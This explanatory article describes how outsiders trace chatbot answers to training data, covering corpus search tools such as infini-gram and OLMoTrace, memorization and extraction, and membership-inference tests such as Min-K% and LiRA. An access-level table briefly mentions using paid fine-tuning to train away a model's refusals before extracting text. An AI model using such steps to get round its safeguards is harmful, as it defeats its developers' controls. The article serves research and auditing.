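# How outsiders trace chatbot outputs to training sources without access to the model's weights

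## What it means to trace an answer to its training source

Tracing a chatbot's answer to its training source means finding which of the texts the chatbot was trained on the answer came from. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, while they process a large collection of text, called a corpus. The companies that make the best-known chatbots publish neither the weights nor the corpus, so outsiders have to reason from the chatbot's replies and whatever text collections and documents are public. An outsider might be a novelist who suspects that a company used her books without paying, or a journalist who wants to know where a chatbot picked up a false story about a war.

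Developers used to disclose more about their training data. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023), an early paper on detecting documents in training data, reports that Meta gave details of the data for its first LLaMA model but declined to for Llama 2, and that OpenAI released no information about the data for GPT-4. Little seems to have changed since. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of the field, says major developers keep the origins of their data secret for commercial reasons.

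### Four things "it came from this page" can mean

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how wide the Moon is and it replies "3,475 kilometers". A NASA fact sheet gives the same figure. A person who says that the answer came from the fact sheet could mean any of these:

- Presence (the technical literature says "membership"): the fact sheet was in the model's training data.
- Memorization: someone could reconstruct the fact sheet, or nearly all of a passage in it, from the model.
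- Support: the fact sheet states what the answer says.
- Influence: the chatbot would have answered differently had the developer left the fact sheet out of training.

An outsider can determine whether a page supports an answer by reading the page. Its presence in the training data, its memorization by the model and its influence on the answer are facts about the model and its history, and the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

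The Moon question comes from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Worledge, Shen and colleagues noted that two research communities were using the word "attribution" for different things. One community looked for sources that back up an output (support), and the other looked for training texts that produced it (influence). A source can support an answer without being in the training data, as a printed almanac that nobody has scanned does for the Moon figure.

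Support without influence is probably usual for well-known facts. If ten thousand pages in the corpus give the Moon's diameter, all of them support the answer, but the answer doesn't depend on any single one, because a model that never saw that page would learn the figure from the other 9,999. Removing all ten thousand may well change the answer. Whether a text had influence therefore depends on whether one imagines leaving out a page, a website, or every copy of a claim.

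A passage can also influence an answer without stating it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, could measure this because they had trained the model themselves, on 365 million passages of web text. They searched those passages for about 5,400 facts in two ways. A keyword search put a passage stating the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of the facts. A method that estimates influence from how each passage would adjust the model's weights did so for only 51.5%. But when they trained the model a little further on the passages found, those from the influence method raised the probability of the right answer over two and a half times as much as those from the keyword search. In one case, the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The passage that scored highest for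 influence was a biography of a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name.

Chang and colleagues also found that for the most common facts, those whose two names occurred together in ten thousand passages or more, the influential passages stated the fact less often than they did for rarer facts. Badly formed questions explain part of this. Another possible reason is that the model learned these facts so early in training that by the end no passage had much effect on it.

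*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) says that a model has memorized a specific piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Its example comes from the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. GPT-4 was given part of a *Times* investigation of the taxi trade and reproduced the next several paragraphs with a few words changed and two sentences missing. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that memorization happens during training, before anyone types a prompt. Extraction happens later, when a user deliberately gets the model to output the copy. A developer can also put a filter between the model and the user, so a chatbot that refuses to recite a text may still have memorized it.

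On that definition, a memorized passage must have been in the training data, though a model learns most of what it learns without memorizing. But an investigator sees only the output, and can wrongly infer from it that a passage was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers removed passages that a model could complete word for word from its training data. Models trained on the filtered data could still complete some of them. Often the filter had missed near duplicates or shorter fragments. In other cases the passage followed a pattern, such as counting, that the model could continue unaided. Completion and presence in the training data still overlapped heavily. A verbatim match is therefore good evidence that the model trained on that text or something very like it, but weaker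 evidence that it trained on one particular copy.

### From web page to reply

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole passage of *n* tokens is the product of the steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

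A model that gives each of fifty successive tokens a probability of 0.9 will produce all fifty about once in 200 attempts. At 0.1 per token, the odds fall to one in 10⁵⁰. A long exact match is therefore hard to attribute to chance, unless the passage is a formula or a list that anyone could continue. The software usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers, and a single reply is only one sample.

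Developers train chatbots in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of a huge corpus. Post-training then uses example conversations and rewards to teach it to answer questions, decline some of them and keep to a certain tone. A phrase in a reply can come from either stage. Outsiders have a rough idea of what the pretraining text contains, because much of it comes from the public web, but they know much less about the conversations a company writes or buys for post-training.

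The main public source of web text is Common Crawl, a non-profit organization that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. The raw copies are full of menus, spam and repetition, so people who build corpora filter them by language and quality and remove duplicates. C4, which Chang and colleagues used, is one such corpus, with about 160 billion tokens of English. *Dolma* (2024) presents a much larger one of three trillion tokens, drawn mostly from Common Crawl with other kinds of text added. Most models had been trained on sources such as Common Crawl by 2023, according to *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, so researchers who can't see a closed corpus often search an open one instead.

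Common Crawl is an imperfect substitute for a model's actual training data. The developer may have filtered out some pages that are in Common Crawl before training, and may have added pages that aren't in it through its own web crawler or a licensing deal.

Duplicates make tracing harder. News sites reprint agency stories, forums quote articles at length, and pirate sites copy whole books. Blocking crawlers from its own site doesn't keep a publisher's articles out of training if other sites carry them. An investigator who finds a distinctive sentence on one page needs to check where else it appears before naming that page as the source.

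### Levels of access

What outsiders can establish depends heavily on what the developer lets them do. Each row of this table includes everything outsiders can do in the rows above it.

| Access | What the investigator can do | Methods it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and read replies | Searching open corpora for the words of a reply; prompting the model to reproduce a text; comparing models, versions and languages |
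| Token probabilities | See how probable the model found the tokens it wrote, and a few alternatives | Many statistical tests of presence; estimating how often a passage would come out without asking thousands of times |
| Paid fine-tuning | Pay the provider to train the model further on chosen examples | Training away refusals before trying to extract text |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it | Exact probabilities for any text; influence estimates for documents the investigator already has |
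| Full access | Search the training data and repeat the training | Looking a text up; estimating influence across the whole corpus; retraining without a text |

Having a model's weights isn't enough to establish whether a particular text was in its training data. Llama 2 is the standard example, since anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download the model, but Meta withheld the list of what went into it. A few developers publish everything, including the training data, as with OLMo-1B, a small model trained on the Dolma dataset. Researchers use these fully open models to check their methods against a known answer before using them on closed chatbots.

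The second level gives less than its name suggests. Google added token probabilities to Gemini on its cloud service in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) explained that developers would see scores for the token the model chose and for its top alternatives. A test of presence usually needs the probability of a text the investigator supplies, which the model might never write.

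Even this access has since shrunk. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A reply described this as intended for all 3.x models. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities whenever the model's reasoning (the work it does before answering) is switched on. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so the first two are the ones to try for probabilities within that family. Anthropic lets developers send Claude requests written for OpenAI's software, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists token probabilities among the settings that this route ignores.

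OpenAI is also restricting access to fine-tuning. In May 2026 it closed self-service fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027, active existing customers will be unable to start new jobs. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, a guide to Amazon's service for renting models, lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. It also lists several Llama models, but they add little for this purpose because their weights are open. Google Cloud still offers fine-tuning for some Gemini models.

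In late 2026, outsiders studying the strongest commercial models have mostly text to work with. Model retirements also limit which experiments they can repeat. After GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 leave OpenAI's standard service on January 14, 2027, nobody will be able to repeat an experiment on them there, however carefully the original researchers described it.

### Answers from a web search

Everything so far assumes that the answer came from the model's weights. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which software searches the web and adds the text of pages it finds to the model's input, along with the user's question. The model can then repeat a page that went online that morning, months after its training ended. If a chatbot repeats a story from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, it matters whether the story was in the training data or the search tool had just fetched it, partly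 because the remedies differ. A developer can block a site from search results in an afternoon, but removing something from the weights requires further training.

To tell whether a claim comes from the model's weights or from retrieval, an investigator can switch search off and ask again, preferably through the model's programming interface, where the investigator controls which tools it gets. If the claim keeps appearing over many repetitions, it is in the weights, unless the question itself revealed it. If it appears only with search on, retrieval is the more likely explanation. A correct, specific answer about a detail first published after training ended also points to retrieval.

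None of these checks is conclusive. A consumer app may search without showing it, draw on the user's earlier conversations, or run a different version of the model from the one developers can call. If a claim appears under both conditions, either route could have produced it in the original conversation.

A developer usually gives one cutoff date for the training data, but *Dated Data* (2024) argues that the effective cutoff can differ from one source to another. In its example, a person asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, but the model's knowledge of the tax code stops at 2022. An investigator who treats the advertised date as exact could mistake an answer from the web for one from the weights, or the reverse. Asking about events well before or after the cutoff helps avoid this mistake.

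A citation next to a chatbot's answer is not evidence that the cited page was in the training data. The page may have been there, but showing that takes separate evidence. If the search software attached the link, it is decent evidence that the system fetched the page during the conversation, though the reader still has to open the page to see whether it supports the answer. Worledge and colleagues point out that methods for generating citations aren't designed to explain why a model wrote what it wrote, and a system can find a supporting page for a sentence the model would have written anyway. With search off, links are less reliable, because the model may generate them token by token like any other text, and the pages may not exist.

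### Asking the chatbot

Asking a chatbot what it trained on is an unreliable way to trace an answer, because training changes a model's weights without necessarily leaving any record in them of which document made which change. Chatbots generally answer questions about their sources, often fluently, but they do so by producing a probable reply, as they do for any other question.

There seem to be no direct tests of whether chatbots can name their training documents, but research on other kinds of self-report gives little reason to trust what chatbots report about themselves. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) examined where chatbots get their standard denial of being conscious. The wording was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used in later training. The paper applies two conditions from the philosophy of testimony. Roughly, a report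 counts as evidence only if it is about the thing in question (reference) and was caused by it (causation). On this view, neither trained denials nor trained affirmations of consciousness count as evidence.

I think the argument carries over to training sources fairly directly. <br>

A chatbot that denies training on copyrighted novels may be repeating a line from its post-training dialogues. One that says it trained on Common Crawl may be repeating what articles about language models commonly report. Either statement could be true, but the chatbot's repeating it would not be a reason to believe it.

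*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) raises a separate concern that what models say about themselves is generic. Because models tend to behave alike, a model can describe itself fairly accurately by describing a typical language model. The paper therefore tests whether a model can predict where its own behavior differs from the norm. It concludes that deployed models lack this self-knowledge, though further training might supply it. A model that says it was trained on "books, websites and Wikipedia" is giving a similarly generic answer, which fits nearly every model and so doesn't identify its particular sources.

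*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reviews studies in which models learned to predict their own responses better than chance, or accurately described habits that fine-tuning had given them, and concludes that models' reports about themselves are not entirely invented. But being able to describe a habit doesn't mean a model can identify the document that taught it. A title that a chatbot names is best treated as a lead, which an investigator can follow up by searching an open corpus for the text or trying to extract it from the model.

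## Searching open text collections for the words of an answer

An outsider who has only a chatbot's reply can search for its wording in text collections that researchers have published. The investigator needs an exact count of a phrase in a fixed collection, plus the documents that contain it. An ordinary web search engine is a poor tool for this because its index keeps changing, isn't tied to any model's training data and may not return every match. Scanning trillions of tokens for every phrase would take far too long, so researchers sort the collection once in advance, and each search then reads only a tiny part of it.

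### Finding a phrase in a sorted text

The sorted list is a suffix array, and a nine-word text is enough to show how one works:

*the cat saw the dog and the cat ran*

A suffix is the stretch from any word to the end of the text, so this text has nine suffixes. The table lists them in alphabetical order.

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the cat ran |
| 2 | 8 | cat ran |
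| 3 | 2 | cat saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 4 | 5 | dog and the cat ran |
| 5 | 9 | ran |
| 6 | 3 | saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 7 | 7 | the cat ran |
| 8 | 1 | the cat saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 9 | 4 | the dog and the cat ran |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 8, 2, 5, 9, 3, 7, 1, 4. The computer doesn't store the suffixes, since it can read them from the original text.

Wherever "the cat" occurs, a suffix starts with "the cat", and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other. A binary search finds them by repeatedly halving the rows that could still match. Row 5, in the middle, starts with "ran", which comes before "the" in the alphabet, so any match must be further down. Row 7 starts with "the cat" and row 6 doesn't, so the matches begin at row 7. Row 8 also matches but row 9 doesn't, so the phrase occurs twice, at words 7 and 1. This search checked only five rows.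 With a trillion rows, each binary search would take about 40 steps.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) presents a search engine of the same name that uses suffix arrays to index four open corpora with a total of five trillion tokens. The index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the array. For RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index takes up about 10 terabytes and took two days to build on one large machine. Infini-gram can count a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average, reading the index from disk.

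An index several times the size of the text becomes expensive to store when the text is the whole web. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the FM-index, a structure that biologists use to search genomes. It keeps a compressed, rearranged copy of the text and only a sample of the suffix array (here, every 32nd entry), and computes the missing entries when a search needs them. The index is less than half the size of the text, but searches are slower. Xu and colleagues estimated that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte of text, would take one machine 1,200 days, or 1,500 machines 19 hours.

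The newest of these tools also finds near matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. It goes through a phrase word by word, tries similar words at each step, and drops any combination that never occurs in the corpus. Without that pruning, the number of combinations would grow too large to search after a few words.

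| Tool | Text indexed | Index size | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | 1.4 trillion tokens (RedPajama) | About 10 TB | Under 20 milliseconds on average |
| Infini-gram mini | 46 TB of text | 20 TB | 0.4 seconds for very short phrases; up to 25 seconds for 1,000 characters |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 1.4 trillion tokens (FineWeb-Edu) | 21.6 TB, including the text | 0.34 milliseconds for exact matches and 0.28 seconds for near matches, or less, in 95% of searches |

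### OLMoTrace

Infini-gram looks up one phrase at a time. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, extended it to take a whole reply and find which parts occur word for word in the training data. They built the tool at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so tracing those models' replies doesn't require a stand-in corpus. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the examples used in post-training.

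The tool first finds the longest matching spans. A span has to occur verbatim in the training data, stay within one sentence and one line, and start and end with whole words. It also can't be part of a longer span that qualifies. A 458-token reply contains about 105,000 possible spans, far too many to look up one by one, but a sorted list lets the tool run just one main search per starting token. Suppose a reply contains "the cat slept", which isn't in the nine-word text above. A search for it ends between rows 8 and 9, where the phrase would belong. Because sorting puts similar beginnings together, the longest match has to be in one of those two rows. Row 8 shares two words with the phrase and row 9 shares one, so the longest match is "the cat".

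Most of these spans are uninformative, so the second step keeps the long and rare ones. For each span, the program multiplies together each token's share of the training data. Eight tokens that each make up a hundredth of the corpus give 10⁻¹⁶. Four tokens that each make up a hundred-thousandth give 10⁻²⁰, so the shorter phrase counts as rarer. The program keeps the spans with the lowest products, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the reply, or 23 spans for a reply of 458 tokens. In the dissertation *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, lead developer Liu (2025) reports that the kept spans averaged 10.4 tokens. When the program chose spans by length alone, the share of replies whose top document was relevant fell from 64% to 57%.

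Next, the program fetches up to ten documents for each span, picking ten at random if there are more. It merges overlapping spans, and also merges excerpts from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that favors documents sharing many uncommon words with the query. The query is the user's prompt plus the whole reply, so a document on the same subject should rank above one that merely shares a phrase.

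Finding the spans and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds on 98 conversations from Ai2 staff, with replies averaging 458 tokens. The developers had GPT-4o score the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, where 2 means the right topic in a slightly different context. GPT-4o's scores agreed fairly well with those a human expert had given an earlier version (a correlation of 0.73). The top document averaged 1.82, and 63% of top documents scored at least 2. The top five documents averaged 1.50, and 55% scored at least 2, so even with the right corpus, nearly half were off the topic or only loosely related to it.

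The software developer Simon Willison got worse results. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a conference biography of himself. The biography wrongly listed him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. He then ran OLMoTrace to see where the model had learned about him. One of the documents it found was about a man named Matt Hall and contained the words "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in". The match explained this stock phrase but neither of the false claims.

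Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of a reply or as evidence for it. For OLMo, a match shows that the words were in the training data, since that is the corpus being searched, but not that the document influenced the reply. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, keyword search and influence estimates often picked different passages. A match also doesn't show that the document supports the reply, since a page may quote a claim in order to deny it.

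### Confident wording that matches nothing

In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) tested whether exact search works best on the passages a model is most confident about, on the theory that a long run of near-certain tokens is probably copied text. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and the Pile, its training corpus. A token's perplexity is one divided by the probability the model gave it, so low perplexity means high confidence. They prompted the model with excerpts from Wikipedia articles on cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics, and collected 800 generations. From these they took every run of at least six tokens in which each token had a probability of 0.9 or more, split the runs into overlapping six-token windows, and looked up each window with infini-gram.

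Of the 4,701 windows, 41% occurred in the Pile. The share ranged from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs, where long drug names recur and the Pile has plenty of biomedical text. About 20% of all windows matched between 1 and 49 documents, few enough for a person to read. Many of the other matches were common phrases, legal boilerplate or fragments of web code.

The true share of matches may be somewhat higher, because Pythia and the infini-gram index divide text into tokens differently, and a search can miss a window that starts or ends in the middle of a word. But 21% of the windows repeated part of the prompt, and the prompts themselves came from the Pile, which inflates the matches. I doubt that either problem changes the main result. A model can predict a phrase with near certainty even if that exact phrase never appeared in its training data, for instance when the topic and the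 preceding sentence leave few other ways to continue.

Wuhrmann and colleagues use the label "memorization" for six-token windows with one to four matches, but six tokens are far shorter than the substantial passage that Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition requires. Their finding that most windows had no match, even though they searched the right corpus, is more useful to an investigator. When a closed chatbot's words don't appear in an open corpus, this may be because the corpus lacks the relevant training data, but there are other possible explanations.

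### Using a stand-in for a closed chatbot's corpus

OLMoTrace needs a model's full training data, so nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can run it on those companies' chatbots. But an investigator can run the same kind of search by hand on a substitute corpus. infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the guide to its free public search service, lists RedPajama, the Pile, C4, one version of Dolma and the OLMo 2 training data among the searchable collections. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* adds seven monthly Common Crawl snapshots, from January to July 2025. Researchers have searched this way for state media in the multilingual corpus CulturaX and for influence campaigns in Common Crawl.

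The investigator first collects several replies with web search switched off and sets aside any wording that came from the question. The investigator then searches for distinctive stretches of each reply, lengthening each stretch until nothing matches and then removing the last word or two. Finally, the investigator reads the matching documents and checks their dates.

Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes a prize-winning short story that readers had accused of being machine-written. Xinyue Liu, a student at Stony Brook University, ran the story through infini-gram and found that the phrase "sour tang of fermenting" resembled a line on a fan-fiction site. The search didn't require knowing which model, if any, had written the story. Her adviser, Tuhin Chakrabarty, calls such finds "circumstantial evidence" that can support an AI detector's score. They are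 weaker evidence about where the words came from, especially when the phrase is only four words long.

How much a match is worth depends heavily on how many other pages have the same words. Suppose someone asks a closed chatbot about folk remedies in an English village, and the reply contains these two twelve-word spans (both invented for this example, as are the counts):

- "the widow Tarrant steeped willow bark in cider and sold it weekly", which occurs three times in the stand-in corpus
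- "talk to your doctor before starting any new supplement or herbal remedy", which occurs 40,000 times

Suppose the investigator reads all three pages about the widow and finds that one belongs to a local history society, one is a blog post that quotes the society and links to it, and one is a forum post that gives the sentence without a source. The chatbot is very unlikely to have produced this name, these ingredients and this word order by chance, so its training data probably contained the sentence or something close to it. The society's page is the best candidate for the original, but the model may have been trained on the blog, the forum or all three. The society may also have copied the sentence from an old parish history that the developer scanned. To strengthen the case, the investigator can ask the chatbot about other details on the society's page, without revealing them in the question.

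The investigator can learn almost nothing about the source of the medical warning from the 40,000 pages that contain it. As with the Moon's diameter, no single page matters much, and the chatbot may have learned the warning in post-training. The search shows only that the warning is common. Both spans are twelve words long, so the investigator couldn't have distinguished them by length alone.

Counts also depend on the size of the collection. A phrase with three hits in C4 is more common than one with three hits in the OLMo 2 data, which is more than 20 times as large. Hits in several corpora may not confirm one another, because most open corpora draw on Common Crawl. Three hits in each of two corpora may be the same three pages.

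### Rare expressions in AI-written novels

Searching for many phrases at once can reveal a pattern that no single match would establish. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, used this approach on self-published novels sold on Amazon. From a sample of 14,419 books, they took the 200 top-grossing books in which an AI detector had flagged more than a quarter of the text, and the 200 top-grossing books with no flagged text. For comparison, they added 200 books that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes.

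The researchers split each book into expressions of five or more words and looked for rare ones that also occur in other books. An expression qualified if it appeared in at most five volumes in Google Books and, to exclude phrases that circulate online, nowhere in infini-gram's web snapshot of 4.7 trillion tokens. They removed the tested books from the Google Books results, then calculated the share of each book's words that belonged to at least one qualifying expression.

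| Group of 200 books | Average share of words in rare expressions |
|---|---|
| Prize winners and nominees | 19.1% |
| Bestsellers with no detected AI text | 37.2% |
| Bestsellers with more than 25% detected AI text | 41.6% |

Bestsellers with no detected AI text reached 37.2%, so most of the 41.6% overlap in the AI-heavy bestsellers seems to come with the genre. The figure doesn't mean that a chatbot copied that share of a novel from other novels. A human thriller writer could plausibly have written "The question circled his mind like a vulture", one of the rare expressions from the AI-heavy books. The difference of 4.4 percentage points between the two groups of bestsellers is statistically solid and widens to 7.2 points among the top 50 books in each group. The gap between bestsellers and prize winners is much larger, but those books also differ in style and subject, and Ai2 describes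 the prize winners as a reference point rather than a matched control.

In Ai2's article, Chakrabarty says that if an expression is absent from the web and appears in very few books, one can say with some confidence that it came from books. The paper is more cautious, saying that the measure captures overall overlap and can't trace a passage to a particular title or establish copying. I find the cautious reading more convincing, because the same test would suggest copying almost as strongly in bestsellers with no detected AI text. The study offers some evidence that AI-heavy bestsellers use more phrasing found in other books, but it didn't examine any model's training data, so it can't show whether a chatbot was trained on a particular novelist's work.

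### False leads

Quotations produce false leads even when the phrase is distinctive. A line from a famous speech may appear in news reports, school essays and books of quotations, so a match with any of them is weak evidence of where the model learned it. Liu, Min and colleagues faced a similar problem when they removed test passages from their corpus, because an identical sentence might mean that the passage had leaked into the corpus or only that both texts quoted the same source.

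When a document has many copies, a search may not show the original. OLMoTrace's developers found that many pretraining documents have more than ten duplicates, but the tool shows at most ten documents per span. If a page has 999 copies and the tool picks ten of the thousand at random, the original has a 1% chance of appearing. Corpus builders who remove duplicates can also keep a repost and delete the page it came from. An investigator who then finds only the repost may mistake it for the source.

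Text written by chatbots is a newer problem. If a page published in 2025 contains a chatbot's exact words, the page's author may have got them from the chatbot. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an estimate that more than half of the books released on Amazon in 2025 contained AI text, but cautions that detectors vary considerably in accuracy. Chakrabarty and colleagues also note that a distinctive expression in an existing book may not have been written by a human.

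The date of a matching text can show whether a chatbot could have written it. The Pile dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so a phrase found in it can't have come from ChatGPT. The Common Crawl snapshots in infini-gram mini are all from 2025, so researchers also need to check when the matching words first appeared on the page. An archived copy from before the chatbot's release shows that the chatbot didn't write the text, although an earlier model could have.

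### Missed sources

Exact search misses text that differs by even one letter. In the 1.4-trillion-token corpus that Yoneda and colleagues searched, "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times. Software settings cause misses too. Infini-gram mini is case-sensitive, and infini-gram finds only matches that line up with its own tokens. A failed search is worth repeating with different capitals, punctuation and starting points.

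Near-match search finds some of what exact search misses. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) had already combined infini-gram's exact matches with close paraphrases to measure how much of a text one could piece together from the web. Yoneda and colleagues searched their corpus for 2,564 questions from AI benchmarks. Exact search flagged 338 as present, and near-match search flagged 36 more. The researchers read those 36 and judged 29 to be real matches. Of the 29, 18 had slightly different wording or punctuation, and 11 were the same problem with different numbers.

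SoftMatcha 2 can't handle freer rewriting because it compares single words. It can't match "U.S." with "United States", let alone a fully reworded sentence. None of these tools can match text across languages unless the investigator translates the phrase back and guesses the original wording. Names, dates and figures survive rewriting better than sentences do. Infini-gram can look for two terms within 100 tokens of each other, so a search for "Tarrant" near "willow bark" could find a retelling that shares no sentence with the reply. If either term is very common, though, infini-gram checks only a sample of the documents and may return zero for terms that do occur together.

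Some sources are missing from the stand-in corpus. Willison reports that Ai2 collected 9.3 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, made a training mix of 5.9 trillion from them, and doesn't collect from sites that forbid it, including paywalled ones. According to Liu, some commercial developers have also scanned printed books. A book or newspaper article could therefore be in a closed model's training data but in none of the open corpora. A search may also match a page that the closed model's developer filtered out.

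These gaps make a failed search much less informative than a successful one. Finding nothing barely lowers the odds that a given article was in the training data, especially if the article is behind a paywall.

Sources can become harder to trace when developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Liu notes that some recent pretraining collections include such rephrased text. A chatbot could then learn a newspaper's reporting from a paraphrase and repeat that paraphrase word for word. Searching the newspaper's archive for those words would find nothing.

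## Testing whether a given text was in the training data

A membership test starts from a text the investigator already has, such as a paywalled article that no open corpus contains. The investigator tests the model on that text rather than searching a corpus, because a model tends to predict text it trained on slightly better than text it didn't. Researchers call a text from the training data a member and any other text a non-member.

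Every such test computes a score S(x), a number that summarizes the model's behavior on the text x, and labels x a member of the training data if the score is above a threshold κ. Raising κ reduces false alarms but makes the test miss more members. The tests differ mainly in how they compute the score, which determines how much access to the model an investigator needs.

### Scores built from token probabilities

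The simplest score uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text on average:

loss(x) = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Training lowers a model's loss on the training text, so a low loss suggests that a text was in the training data. The membership score is minus the loss. But loss mostly reflects how predictable a text is. A standard contract clause has a low loss in almost any model, whether or not that exact contract was in the corpus.

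Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the tokens the model found hardest to predict. Their reasoning was that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, and a familiar one contains fewer. Their score, Min-K%, is:

Min-K%(x) = the average of log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities

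"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" found that k = 20 worked best for the Min-K% score. Suppose a text has ten tokens, eight with a probability of 0.5, one with 0.04 and one with 0.01. Its loss is about 1.34, and its Min-20% score, the average log-probability of its two least likely tokens, is about −3.9. A second text whose ten tokens all have a probability of 0.26 has nearly the same loss, but its Min-20% score is about −1.3, so it looks much more likely to have been in the training data.

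The likelihood-ratio test, known as LiRA, deals with predictable texts more directly. The investigator trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that about half of them see the text x and half don't. This gives two ranges of losses for x, one for each case, which the test treats as bell curves. The score compares how well the target model's loss fits each curve:

LiRA(x) = p_in(loss(x)) / p_out(loss(x))

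For example, reference models that trained on a certain text might have an average loss of 2.8 on it, and the others 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.85, that loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the target trained on the text as if it didn't. A contract clause would have a low loss in both groups, so a low loss in the target model would no longer count as evidence that it trained on the clause.

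All three scores require the model's probability for every token of the tested text, so today they are practical mainly for open-weight models. In 2023, Shi and colleagues could still run Min-K% on a version of GPT-3. LiRA also requires data resembling the training corpus and enough computing power to train dozens of models, so researchers run it on small models they train themselves.

### How often a positive result is right

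At a given threshold, a test's true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Papers often summarize performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC (area under the curve that plots one rate against the other). The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

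A test can have a decent AUC and still be useless for making accusations, because the AUC includes thresholds at which the test flags a large share of texts that weren't in the training data. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, usually 1% or 5%. An investigator still can't work out from these rates alone how often a positive result is right, because that also depends on how many of the tested texts were in the training data.

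Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 articles, of which 100 were in the training data, and sets the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. The test will wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900 articles, however many of the 100 it correctly identifies.

| | Test that catches 20% of members | Test that catches 2% of members |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged, out of 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Non-members flagged, out of 900 | 9 | 9 |
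| Correct alarms | 20 of 29 (69%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |

More generally, if a fraction m of the texts are members, the share of correct alarms is:

m × true-positive rate / [m × true-positive rate + (1 − m) × false-positive rate]

If only 10 of the 1,000 articles were in the training data, the better test would flag 2 of them along with about 10 non-members, so about one in six of its flags would be correct. An auditor of a closed model doesn't know how likely a text was to be in the training data before testing it. That probability may be close to 1 for a widely copied news story and close to 0 for an unpublished manuscript, so the same score justifies very different conclusions about the two.

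### Tests that may have detected dates

Measuring any of these rates requires texts known to be in or out of the training data. Developers kept their training data secret, so Shi and colleagues sorted texts by date. Their benchmark, WikiMIA, has 394 Wikipedia articles about events before 2017, which most models had probably trained on, and 394 about events after the start of 2023, which models released before then couldn't have seen. Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72 across five open models, compared with 0.67 for the test that uses the loss. When tested on GPT-3 with excerpts from books, Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.88.

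But articles from 2015 and 2023 also mention different years, people and events, so a test can separate the two groups by detecting when a text was written rather than whether the model trained on it. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) examined this with Pythia, whose training corpus is public, and found that the tests scored better as the gap in dates widened. When the texts inside and outside the training data came from the same source and period, the tests often barely beat guessing.

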